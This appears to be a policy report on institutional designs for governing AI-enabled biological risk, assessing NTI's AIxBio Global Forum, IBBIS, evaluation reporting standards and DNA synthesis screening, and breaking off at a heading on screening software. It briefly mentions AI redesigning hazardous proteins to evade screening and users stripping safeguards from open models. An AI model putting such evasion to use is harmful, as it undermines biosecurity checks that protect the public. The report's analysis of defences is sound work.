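# Institutional models for international bodies on AI and biological risk

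## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and what could an international body do about it?

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence helps someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or a toxin. The harm may be deliberate, as when a person uses an AI system to plan an attack, or accidental, as when AI makes it easy for a laboratory to start work that its staff do not know how to contain. Biosecurity covers measures against the deliberate misuse, theft or release of biological agents and knowledge, while biosafety covers measures against accidents. The intersection of AI and the life sciences is often called AIxBio, read "AI by bio".

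Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that people can use it both to do good and to cause serious harm. A complete ban would block medical advances as well as dangerous uses. The people who could design narrower restrictions work in AI companies, biology departments, DNA manufacturers and security ministries, and these groups rarely meet. In 2024 NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers) observed that no international body coordinated their efforts. Several organisations have since tried to fill that gap. It remains an open question whether such a body should be an independent non-profit, part of an intergovernmental or standard-setting organisation, or some mixture.

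### Three kinds of AI

NTI sorts the relevant technology into large language models, biological design tools and automated science. They help in different ways, and the evidence about each varies in quality.

General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise research, plan experiments, write analysis code and suggest why an experiment failed. This helps students, and it might also help someone with bad intentions and little training. How much it helps such a person depends on what was holding them back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the studies. On one written test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. On eight sets of tasks that needed only a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times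 more accurate than novices with the internet alone. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it gave modest gains on intermediate steps. That study used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and some researchers think it understates the danger because hands-on skill matters less than biologists suppose.

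A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological components. Researchers use these tools to design proteins that bind to a disease target, stabilise vaccine ingredients and rank viral mutations for monitoring. Chan and colleagues report that scientists used one family of these models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that 16 of the resulting phages were viable. If misused, the same tools might enhance a harmful trait or hide a known hazard from safety software. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

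Design tools that turn one genetic sequence into another also can't be trained to decline requests as a chatbot can, so safeguards have to be applied through the training data, rules on access and checks on what the tools produce. Developers no longer control much of this. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can monitor its use or take it back.

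Automated laboratories are the third kind. Robots carry out experiments that software specifies, sometimes in a "cloud lab" that customers use remotely. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and executed 36,000 experiments at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Automation makes science faster and easier to repeat. It could also let someone without laboratory skills run experiments, with no colleague there to ask what they were for. The experts Teran interviewed thought this was still some way off, because cloud labs could automate particular workflows but not switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

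### The state of the risk in 2026

Teran's scan, which NTI published in spring 2026, describes steady improvement in design tools, with physical laboratories lagging behind computation and governance lagging behind both. Language models advanced faster. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a model, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that its maker judged able to give meaningful help to users with some technical background, though not expert-level help with a new catastrophic weapon. Consistent with the scan, Chan and colleagues wrote in September that AI adds to what people can do, mostly in digital work, and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They expect that barrier to weaken as the technology matures for laboratories that design, test and learn in a continuous cycle. Teran's experts thought such systems were two to five years away and that their gains could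 be hard to reverse. The case for acting in 2026 therefore rests more on where capabilities are heading and how long institutions need to respond than on a demonstrated catastrophe.

### Where risk can be reduced, and by whom

A harmful biological design can hurt people only after someone turns it into physical material and makes that material work, so there are at least three places to intervene.

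Model developers choose what goes into the training data, who gets access, what the model refuses and whether to publish the weights. When a model runs on their own servers, they can also see how people use it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). No law required the company to look for such use, and it blocked the scientists voluntarily.

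Most laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, which can check the sequence and the customer before shipping, a practice known as synthesis screening. Conventional screening software looks for similarity to known hazards, and researchers have shown that AI can redesign a hazardous protein so that the software misses it. They disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software caught far more of the redesigned proteins. Equipment manufacturers also have a role in screening, because when a laboratory makes DNA on its own benchtop machine, an outside supplier may never see the order.

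The last point is the laboratory, where managers can keep logs, maintain physical containment and require a human to approve risky steps. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, a research organisation based in the US and the UK, argues that policy has neglected this point by concentrating on deliberate misuse. AI will probably bring hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories into biological work, with harmless intentions but few precautions. The paper's proposals include containment standards for self-driving laboratories and a central registry of incidents and near misses.

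No single group controls all three points, and leaders in both the AI and DNA manufacturing industries have asked for a rule that neither industry could impose alone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Ossoff (2026), a US senator's letter to the White House science office, quotes their warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode". *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented the letter as a truce among competitors. The rule would probably place little burden on AI companies, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers, whose products it would cover, signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by FAI,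 a think tank that helped organise the letter.

An American law would still not cover suppliers elsewhere, and a customer turned away in one country can try a supplier in another. Teran notes that official cooperation between the United States and China is difficult, but that unofficial meetings between their experts continue to work. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) offers some support for this. INHR, a group with a base in Geneva, drafted the text, and institutions from China, India, Russia, the United States and Switzerland endorsed it. Endorsements by research centres don't bind governments, but they suggest that experts in rival states can agree on the substance.

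This is the argument for a multi-stakeholder body, which includes governments, companies, scientists and civil society. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024), the founding paper of one such body, adds that fairness is also a reason, since countries with little AI of their own would share in the consequences of misuse. However, the broader the membership, the less members can safely share. Companies may regard the details of their safeguards as trade secrets, and some of what members most need to discuss is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

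### Five jobs

An international body could do five jobs: share assessments of the risk, set a research agenda, build tools, set standards and check compliance. People often call all of these "coordination", but they demand different things. For example, a body that wanted to improve how AI companies report their capability evaluations would face different demands in each job. These evaluations test what a system can do on specified tasks, here tasks relevant to biological misuse. Companies publish some of the results when they release a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the level of detail varies, and companies withhold some results entirely because they are sensitive.

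*Sharing assessments* would mean getting existing results to the people who need them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts information into three tiers. Under its scheme, companies should generally publish the research question, the broad method and the main findings. They should share detailed threat models and analysis only within trusted networks of agencies, researchers and other developers, and specific vulnerabilities only with those responsible for fixing them. An international body might run the trusted network. Its members would have to trust one another with secrets, but nobody would have to change how they test.

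*Setting a research agenda* would mean deciding which gaps in knowledge make the reports hard to use, and persuading funders and scientists to work on them. One gap is whether a high score on a written test predicts success in a laboratory. Another, which several of Teran's experts called urgent, is how much risk is tolerable. The field has produced many measurements without first settling this, so a government can't tell from a company's score, however precise, whether to act.

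*Building tools* would give people resources they can use without joining an organization. One example is the three-page reporting template in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Another is a set of 542 prompts that the US non-profit SecureBio wrote to test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. SecureBio now repeats the test on models from ten developers because, as its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains, a report written at launch doesn't show how the model behaves months later.

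*Setting standards* means stating what a good report must contain. STREAM, the scheme that comes with the template, has 28 criteria, ranging from elementary ones, such as the number of test questions, to demanding ones, such as what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Where a detail is too sensitive to print, the company shows it to an independent third party, which vouches for it in the report. Eight authors from research groups and universities wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, academia and civil society. They call it a standard, and it has the content of one, but people must also agree to follow it, and eight authors can't secure that agreement by themselves. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found in June 2026 that there was still no agreed way to judge a related matter,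 whether a model's safeguards work.

*Checking compliance* means comparing what companies do with what the standard requires. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 STREAM criteria. Each of 16 criteria was met, in part or in full, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. The study is a limited model for compliance checking because all three graders had helped to write STREAM. The companies had also published their reports before STREAM existed, so the results are a baseline.

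None of the three reports gave an example test question. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, had recommended in March that they include one, with any hazardous content removed, and the reports came out between April and June. This is weak evidence that the companies were unwilling, since they had only a few months to change their habits, but it is decent evidence that a body can issue guidance without changing its own members' practice.

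Checks have more effect when somebody with legal power wants the results. The European Commission's AI Office, a public authority with legal power that helps to implement the EU's AI Act, has hired a consortium to build biological threat evaluations. SecureBio, a non-profit, is the member developing them (SecureBio, 2026). The five jobs need not all belong to one organisation, and an organisation well suited to the first three may be badly suited to the last.

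### The range of institutional forms

The possible bodies vary in how much authority others have given them. At one end is the independent convener, a non-profit that brings the parties together and has no authority delegated by states. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum began this way, as did IBBIS, a Swiss-based foundation that works on DNA screening. At the other end is the intergovernmental organisation, which states create and govern, usually under a treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, is the example people in this field cite most readily.

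Two forms lie between these. An industry-only body like the Frontier Model Forum has no public authority, but its members own one of the control points and could bind themselves. A hosted body uses another organisation's legal status, staff and premises while keeping some governance of its own. One example is the Global Partnership on AI, whose secretariat is inside the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states.

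| Form | Who governs it | Whose conduct it can commit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent convener | Its own board or founder | Nobody's; it persuades | IBBIS |
| Industry-only body | Member companies | Its members', if they agree | Frontier Model Forum |
| Hosted body | Its own members, within the host's rules | Usually nobody's directly; it borrows the host's access to states | Global Partnership on AI |
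| Intergovernmental organisation | Member states | States', as far as the treaty allows | ICAO |

Standard-setting bodies, which adopt common technical rules through a formal procedure, fall at different points in this range. ICAO is intergovernmental, while the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is not. A body can have a formal procedure without a treaty, and vice versa.

NTI's 2024 paper compared seven organisations across this range and found a drawback in each. NTI credited IBBIS with building tools but thought its reach might suffer without official ties to the UN. It considered the Global Partnership representative but noted that the partnership did not develop standards or put its recommendations into practice. NTI was choosing a form for its own project and gave each organisation only a line or two of pros and cons, so the comparison is more useful for raising questions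 than for judging the organisations.

### Four tests

A fair comparison of these institutional forms uses the same measures for each. Four measures matter most here, and the wrong number can easily make an institution look better than it is on any of them.

Speed is the number of months from a proposal to usable guidance, and then from that guidance to its adoption. The two intervals need to be counted separately because a small group can produce guidance very quickly and never get it adopted. Teran puts OpenAI's release cadence for its GPT-5 family at roughly six weeks, so a body that took two years to write a document would finish it about seventeen releases later. By then, guidance tied to one model's abilities would be useless, but guidance on how to report a test might still be useful.

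A body is legitimate when those affected accept that it has the right to set rules or guidance. They may accept this because the procedure was fair or because the results are good. To assess legitimacy, one can look at who had a vote, whether outsiders could comment on a draft, and whether governments or companies that took no part in the drafting still rely on the result. Fair procedure takes time, so a body often has to work more slowly to gain legitimacy.

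Reach is the share of the relevant states, companies and laboratories whose conduct the body changes. Those that attend meetings or sign agreements count only once they act differently. Which actors are relevant depends on the control point, so reach can only be judged for a named control point. For the most advanced language models, a body that changed the practice of ten or so developers would have reached most of the field. For biological design tools, the same ten companies would be a very small part of the field, which has more than a thousand tools in 76 countries, many of them from academic groups.

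A body is sustainable if its funding and mandate can outlast its founder. Funding is more likely to last if the largest donor provides only a small share of it and if some contributors are obliged to pay. Intergovernmental organisations can charge member states mandatory dues, called assessed contributions, while most non-profits rely on voluntary gifts, often for stated purposes. The mandate is more likely to last if it is set out in a document the founder cannot change alone, and if someone else would take up the work should the founder lose interest.

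## How was the AIxBio Global Forum designed, and what has it done since 2024?

The AIxBio Global Forum is a group of AI developers, biologists, biosecurity specialists and policy experts that NTI brought together in 2024 and still runs. NTI explained its choice of structure in a white paper before the Forum had produced much, and gave a target date for making the Forum independent, so readers can check both the reasoning and the results.

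### From a recommendation to a first meeting

The proposal comes from a 2023 report for NTI by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. They interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biology and security, then made six recommendations of their own. The first was to create an international "AI-Bio Forum" that would meet regularly, develop safeguards for AI models and spread good practice among developers.

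The specialists disagreed about what kind of body the world needed. A few wanted a formal one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Others thought AI was changing too fast, and touched too many sectors, for formal central oversight to work. They also disagreed about how to handle information hazards. A few wanted to keep the most sensitive work inside government security agencies, some preferred a restricted circle of trusted developers and institutions, and one suggested a formal mechanism independent of governments. Carter and colleagues settled neither dispute, and left the future Forum to devise its own strategy for hazardous information.

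NTI held a scoping meeting on 11 January 2024 and the first full meeting, online, on 10 and 11 April. According to NTI, more than 25 people took part in the April meeting, including representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US. The participants, who had accepted an invitation to plan the Forum, supported the project. They also stressed the need to involve countries without advanced AI, for which, one participant said, "the risks will come for free". In June, experts met in Cambridge, England, and discussed the white paper. NTI reports that they made concrete recommendations on how to structure and run the Forum. NTI published the paper in July.

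NTI wanted to move quickly partly because it believed no other international body was doing this work, but by July another group was. In May 2024 a dialogue run by INHR and CNAS, a Washington think tank, had set up its own AIxBio working group. The parent dialogue deals mainly with military AI and includes retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from 13 countries, including Russia. It doesn't duplicate the Forum, whose members are closer to the laboratories and the AI companies. But it led to INHR's 2025 recommendations to governments, so the Forum has never been the only way for experts from rival states to reach agreement.

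### The white paper

NTI wanted a body that had international reach and technical expertise, could keep up with the technology, and could deal with governments and other international organisations. It compared seven existing bodies to find a suitable structure.

| Organisation | Form | Advantage, in NTI's view | Drawback, in NTI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Technical secretariat inside the OECD | Globally representative, with technical and social expertise | Makes no standards or tools; does not put its recommendations into practice |
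| Partnership on AI | Independent non-profit whose members are companies and non-profits | Gives businesses research and guidance on AI | No standards or tools so far; no government representation |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Foundation that finances research with public and private donations | Can address risks on the horizon; supports new technology | Shapes markets instead of making standards or tools |
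| World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) | Independent membership organisation | Supports people who work with nuclear materials | Sets no standards; supports no research |
| ICAO | UN agency | Representative; produces technical standards; considers social impact | Standards take more than two years |
| IBBIS | Independent foundation | Develops tools; seeks to strengthen standards | Reach may be limited without official ties to the UN |
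| World Economic Forum | Global non-profit | Promotes cooperation between the public and private sectors | Sets no standards; develops no tools |

On this basis, NTI recommended that the Forum start as an independent non-profit resembling the World Economic Forum and IBBIS. Like the World Economic Forum, it would give both companies and the public sector a place in its governance. For practical work, NTI's model was IBBIS, which had a consortium of technical experts working on specific projects, a board and advisory group meant to balance regional representation against the ability to act, and a policy of openness about its finances. NTI also wanted temporary working groups, which both organisations had. It thought independence would help governments and companies trust that the Forum's advice was based on science and free of political pressure.

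This advice was for the short term. NTI thought the Forum would later have to change to gain influence and last, and the paper gives three options.

The most ambitious option was to fold the Forum into a UN agency or another international standard-setting body responsible for AI safety, modeled on ICAO. ICAO has the credibility of a UN agency and 193 member states, all of which can attend its assembly. Between assemblies, decisions are made by a smaller elected council that includes the states most important to air transport. NTI thought a similar structure could give extra weight to the countries where AI development is concentrated without shutting out the rest. It also liked that ICAO promotes the growth of aviation as well as its safety, because a body focused only on danger might lose industry support. But ICAO's process takes about two years on average, which NTI judged too slow for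 AI. NTI also noted that the AI industry is much harder to define than the aviation industry, so it would be unclear who should represent it. NTI suggested that a faster process might be possible but didn't describe one.

The Forum could also stay independent. It would keep its speed and its focus on AIxBio but have less influence on global norms, though partnerships with the UN or industry standard-setters might compensate for this. According to NTI, to justify staying independent, the Forum would have to show that it could develop effective ways to reduce risk and that "key stakeholders are adopting these solutions".

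The remaining option was to join an AI initiative such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that already brought technology companies and civil society together. The Partnership did no biosecurity work but could add some. NTI worried that the Partnership might lack the credibility to influence a wide range of governments because it wasn't a UN agency.

NTI then conceded that states were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI in the current political climate. Without such a body, it favoured remaining independent and taking what it called a mini-lateralist approach, which means starting with a small group of willing states and letting others join later. It didn't name any states or say what they would commit to.

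In the paper, NTI suggested that philanthropies or governments might fund the Forum, and that its leaders should protect it from undue influence by any one funder. NTI gave no budget and left the rules on information hazards to the first meetings. Its target was for the Forum to operate as an independent entity with dedicated staff within two to three years.

### Does the comparison support the choice?

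IBBIS is an awkward model for NTI to recommend, because NTI created it. In October 2023 Carter and colleagues described it as an organisation that NTI had incubated and that would probably launch later that year. NTI had been open about this connection elsewhere but didn't mention it in the white paper. IBBIS had also been operating for only a few months when NTI offered it as a model in mid-2024. It was an example of how to design a board and an advisory group, but it was too new to provide evidence that the arrangement changed anyone's conduct.

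The evidence for the World Economic Forum was not much better. NTI wrote that the World Economic Forum and IBBIS "market themselves as effective conveners", but this only describes how they present themselves. NTI listed as the World Economic Forum's drawback that it sets no standards and develops no tools. The Global Partnership and the Partnership on AI had the same drawback, and NTI recommended neither as a starting model. NTI should have explained why it still recommended the World Economic Forum, since one of the new Forum's three stated goals was to spread tools and good practice.

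A more serious problem is that the table can't show which of the seven organisations is best. NTI listed the qualities it wanted but didn't say which mattered most, and it didn't score each organisation on them. The only feature it recorded for all seven was whether they worked on standards, where ICAO and IBBIS do well and the World Economic Forum does badly. A reader who cared most about standards would choose ICAO. NTI noted that ICAO is slow, but it didn't record the speed of the other six, so a reader couldn't compare them on that. It also didn't record whether any of the seven had stable funding.

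The selection is also odd. NTI was choosing a structure for a biosecurity body, yet it left out the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization. It also left out ISO, the best-known standard-setter outside the UN system. The long-term options omit hosting, although the first organisation in the table is an example of it. The objection to joining the Partnership on AI, that it isn't a UN agency, applies equally to staying independent.

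I think most of this does less damage to the recommendation than to the table.

NTI wrote the paper for discussion, to advise a body that had no staff. The first step it proposed was easy to reverse, because a non-profit can join a larger organisation later, whereas states take years to set up a UN agency and rarely close one. The two models also served different purposes. One was an example of how to seat companies and governments together, which didn't require it to make tools, and NTI looked to IBBIS for the tools. NTI also knew what founding such a body involved because it had built IBBIS.

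The World Economic Forum's later work on biosecurity is consistent with that narrower role. An October 2025 article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes how the World Economic Forum worked with CEPI and IBBIS to bring together leaders from science, industry and civil society to discuss the importance of biosecurity, including at that year's BIO convention, a large biotechnology trade event. This supports using the World Economic Forum as a model for convening senior people, but provides little evidence about how to get them to act afterwards.

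The paper's most useful part is the condition it attached to independence. Assessing the Forum's record requires knowing whether it has developed effective safeguards and whether anyone has adopted them.

### Working groups, scans and a public statement

Within three months of publishing the paper, NTI had convened working groups on the two subjects it had proposed. One, on guardrails for biological design tools, met online on 25 September 2024. The other, on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, met on 17 October. According to NTI, more than 50 experts took part across the two sessions. The first group discussed managed access, which limits the riskier tools to approved users, and ways to screen design tools' inputs and outputs. The second wanted regular scans of new technology, more standardised third-party evaluations and a clear high-level account of the risk.

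Finished work on managed access took until January 2026, sixteen months after the September meeting, when Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposed sorting tools into four levels of risk. Developers would release tools at the lowest level openly. At the other three, users would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rose. Anyone who downloads a model's code and weights can remove its safeguards, so developers could apply easier checks to people who use the model only through an API, which keeps it on the developer's server. Good security could therefore also mean wider access. Carter and Butchello also asked funders to offer cheap computing to developers who follow the scheme, which matters because academic groups often have no money to run a server for outside users.

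The first horizon scan took about as long. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, published it in March 2026, seventeen months after the working group had asked for one, and the plan is to produce a new scan every six months. According to NTI, the author consults published work and 10 to 20 experts, the Forum's working group reviews a draft, and each scan looks about three years ahead for policymakers, researchers and developers. The second scan followed that spring. Its interviews closed on 1 April, and when Anthropic and OpenAI released major models later that month, Teran added a supplement covering them, which would have been difficult for a body that needed its members' formal approval for each text.

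Sixteen or seventeen months is still a long time for an organisation whose main advantage was supposed to be speed. NTI had ruled out ICAO's process as too slow because it takes about two years, but that process ends with a standard adopted by a large intergovernmental body, whereas the Forum had a proposal by two authors and a survey of the field. The comparison is rough, since NTI may not have started either project right after the meetings, and a new organisation's first products usually take longest. Even so, an independent non-profit isn't automatically fast, and its speed advantage seems to lie more in starting and revising work than in finishing it.

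A third project tracks the origin of genetic designs. NTI and a software company, Lattice Automation, built a prototype that records how someone generated or altered a sequence and signs the record with a cryptographic key. The record travels with the sequence, and NTI says that anyone who receives it can see where the design came from. A DNA supplier could use this to judge an unusual order. But the system works only if designers' software creates the record and suppliers read it, and Carter and Butchello point out that users who hold a complete open model can remove such features.

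The Forum's best-known product is a public warning released in July 2025, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*. It argues that AI could make biological attacks easier, make their worst effects more severe and weaken defences such as DNA screening and disease surveillance. It also says that designing pathogens worse than those in nature could become feasible "within the next few years" without adequate safeguards. The list of signatories grew to 43 and includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, an Anthropic employee and four people at Chinese institutions, among them the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

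This wide range of signatories agreed only in general terms that governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society should work together on governance and technical safeguards. They named no rule, deadline or responsible institution. NTI's accompanying announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, contains specific proposals, such as making biosecurity a factor in research funding decisions, but presents them as NTI's own. The signatories acted as individuals, and according to the statement, their affiliations imply no endorsement by their employers. The statement therefore shows that experts in several countries share a view of the danger, but it doesn't commit Anthropic or any Chinese institute to anything.

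NTI took the statement to governments. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) advertised a lunchtime event in Geneva during a meeting of the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Earlier that year, at the AI summit in Paris, experts from government AI safety institutes had discussed taking part in the Forum, according to NTI. Both efforts gave the Forum access to officials, but neither seems to have led to a decision by a state.

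### Who belongs to the Forum

NTI's project page, *AIxBio Global Forum*, put the membership at more than 25 in August 2026 and named 19 people who wished to be listed. They come from a wide range of countries, including Argentina, China, India, Jordan, Nigeria and Singapore, which fits the promise to involve countries that don't lead in AI. Only one of them works for a major AI developer, Google DeepMind. Another works for ARIA, a British public research funder, but none with a stated employer works for a ministry or regulator.

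The unnamed members may fill some of these gaps, but NTI's claim that the Forum's recommendations carry "the full weight of international consideration" is still hard to assess. NTI describes working groups that pass their results to the full Forum for discussion. It doesn't describe a vote, a board with seats for companies and governments, or a period for outside comment. In the white paper, representation in governance was a central reason for copying the World Economic Forum.

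The Forum's work is also hard to distinguish from NTI's. The Forum's list of activities includes advice that NTI sent to the US government in its own name. Much of the published output depends on a few people whom NTI engages. Teran, a consultant, wrote both horizon scans, and Sarah Carter, also a consultant, was the lead author of the 2023 report and the 2026 managed access framework. Carter and Butchello state that they alone wrote the framework, though they drew on an online workshop and 21 interviews, six of them with people who had managed access or considered it. It isn't clear how much of this work would continue if NTI stopped engaging them.

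### The working group on evaluation practice

The most ambitious project began in the summer of 2026, when NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a working group on biological capability evaluations, with technical input from SecureBio. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the plan. The participants come from organisations that develop or run these evaluations in China, the European Union, the UK and the US, where methods have developed separately with little technical exchange. As a result, two evaluators can report different results for the same model without anyone knowing why. Sometimes the cause is as minor as the model's reasoning effort setting, because a model may score differently on "high" than on "max", and evaluators don't always report which they used.

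The group has four lines of work:

- **Comparability.** Members will work out which conditions must be identical before anyone compares two results, and which may differ as long as the evaluators report them. Where the published evidence doesn't support a comparison, they will say so and identify the study that would.
- **Relevance to risk.** Members will match the abilities that tests measure to published accounts of who might cause harm and how, to see whether a higher score would remove a real obstacle for an attacker.
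- **Validity.** Members will examine whether tests measure what they are supposed to, whether scores hold up across repeated runs and different graders, and whether test questions have leaked into training data or become too easy.
- **Use in decisions.** Capability evaluations, tests of safeguards and uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance, support different conclusions. Members will specify what further evidence a company or government needs before it acts on each kind of result. A low capability score, for instance, is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability and the testers tried hard enough to bring it out.

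The planned products are a research agenda, a classification of evaluations, a reporting template and an exercise in interpretation. The template will partly overlap with STREAM's existing one. The new template's advantage would be that people who run the tests in four jurisdictions had helped to write it and might use it at work.

The exercise is the more original idea. Participants will all take the same finding, real or hypothetical, and say what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release. If they disagree, the organisers will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or had different thresholds for action. This is a sensible way to address the complaint by Teran's experts that the field has plenty of measurements but no agreed level of tolerable risk. It could at least show whether American and Chinese evaluators disagree about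 the facts or about how cautious to be.

The group has also ruled out running or certifying evaluations of individual models, auditing or endorsing companies' safety frameworks, and making release decisions for anyone. NTI describes the reporting conventions it will publish as voluntary. These limits exclude checking compliance, the last of the five jobs an international body might do, but leave the other four in some form.

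Forum participants may discuss only material that is already lawfully public, and only at a general level. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, laboratory protocols or unpublished data, even with names removed. Meetings are by invitation. NTI doesn't publish the membership, and under the Chatham House Rule nobody may reveal who said what.

These rules keep hazardous information out altogether, which settles the question about information hazards that the white paper had left open. This approach is attractive for a group that includes Chinese and American evaluators. The specialists whom Carter and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were unsure whether export control laws covered biosecurity tools and databases, and one of the new group's rules forbids exchanging non-public "technical data or technology", which suggests that NTI had such laws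 in mind. Companies are also more likely to send people to a meeting where nobody will ask for their secrets.

The group can study only what companies choose to publish, and they tend to withhold the most sensitive results. It can recommend what a report should contain, but it can't look at an unpublished report to see whether the recommendation would have helped. It also can't serve as the trusted network that the Frontier Model Forum had in mind for detailed threat models. Keeping the membership private probably makes discussion franker, but it means a government deciding whether to rely on the group's template can't check which developers took part.

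The connection with China doesn't depend entirely on the Forum. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) came out of separate unofficial talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology. NTI's relationships made the statement possible and would presumably survive under another institutional form. The working group adds regular contact among the people who do the testing.

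### Adoption and independence

By the white paper's condition, the Forum should now be able to point to organisations that use its solutions. The closest case is at CEPI, the vaccine funder in NTI's table. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes a planned AI platform for vaccine development in which access will depend on risk, with stricter checks for users of more dangerous capabilities. The plan closely resembles the managed access framework, which is unsurprising, since Carter is the framework's lead author and advises CEPI on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio, the philanthropy that paid for the framework, is also CEPI's partner in the project.

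This may show only that ideas spread through people who work for several organisations in a small field, and calling it adoption of the Forum's work would be a stretch. The article mentions neither NTI nor the Forum, and says that no established best practices exist for biosecurity in biological AI tools. CEPI is still building the platform. Tiered access also predates the framework. Google DeepMind already let anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 through an API while reserving the downloadable weights for non-commercial users. Spreading ideas through shared staff is still a real form of influence for an independent convener, but it is hard to measure and easy to overstate.

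There is less evidence about the effects of the Forum's other outputs. No government, AI developer or DNA supplier appears to have publicly adopted the metadata system or based a rule on the scans, though some may use them privately. In autumn 2026 the managed access framework was less than a year old, and the evaluation group had only just begun. Still, after more than two years, the Forum had produced a good deal of useful writing, but very little change in anyone's conduct had been documented.

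The Forum had not become independent either. NTI had allowed two to three years for this, a period ending between mid-2026 and mid-2027. In August 2026 NTI still listed the Forum among its projects, with no separate legal entity, board, staff or budget, and NTI employees decided who was suitable for the new working group. In September an NTI vice president described the working groups as run by NTI. NTI could still meet the later date, but its history suggests that the target was optimistic. In 2018 it launched the programme that led to its DNA screening tool, and IBBIS, which now distributes the tool, had still not opened in October 2023.

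## How does an independent foundation change practice without legal authority?

IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, is a better test of the independent model than the AIxBio Global Forum. It is a separate legal entity that concentrates on one control point, the sale of made-to-order DNA. It has had a finished product since 2024 but can't make any company use it.

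NTI created IBBIS because it thought governments had failed to keep up with biotechnology. NTI cites the Global Health Security Index, in which 94% of countries had no national oversight measures for dual-use research. A foundation can't supply that oversight, but it can make good practice cheaper and easier to define, in the hope that buyers and governments will later require it.

### A foundation in Geneva

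NTI launched IBBIS on 15 February 2024, at an event alongside the Munich Security Conference, and based it in Geneva. It introduced Piers Millett, a microbiologist by training, as executive director, along with 13 advisers from 12 countries, including China, India, Pakistan and Zambia (NTI, 2024). NTI had found philanthropic money for the initial running costs.

Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)* describes IBBIS as a Swiss foundation. Under Swiss law, a foundation is a set of assets that a founder has dedicated to a stated purpose. It has no members or shareholders. Because it is a legal person separate from its founder, it can hire staff, sign contracts, own software and accept gifts, and the founder can't simply take the assets back. The founder's charter sets out how people join the board, and sitting members commonly choose their successors.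 A public authority checks that the board spends the assets on the stated purpose, and the board must normally appoint an outside auditor.

This protects the mandate better than the Forum's position as an NTI project does. But while the supervisor can object if the board spends the money on something else, it has no particular reason to ask whether DNA companies or governments had a fair hearing. The legal form doesn't give any of them a seat either. NTI's launch announcement named the advisers but no board members, and advisers don't control a foundation. IBBIS's legitimacy therefore depends mostly on whom it consults and whether they find its work useful.

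### Free screening software

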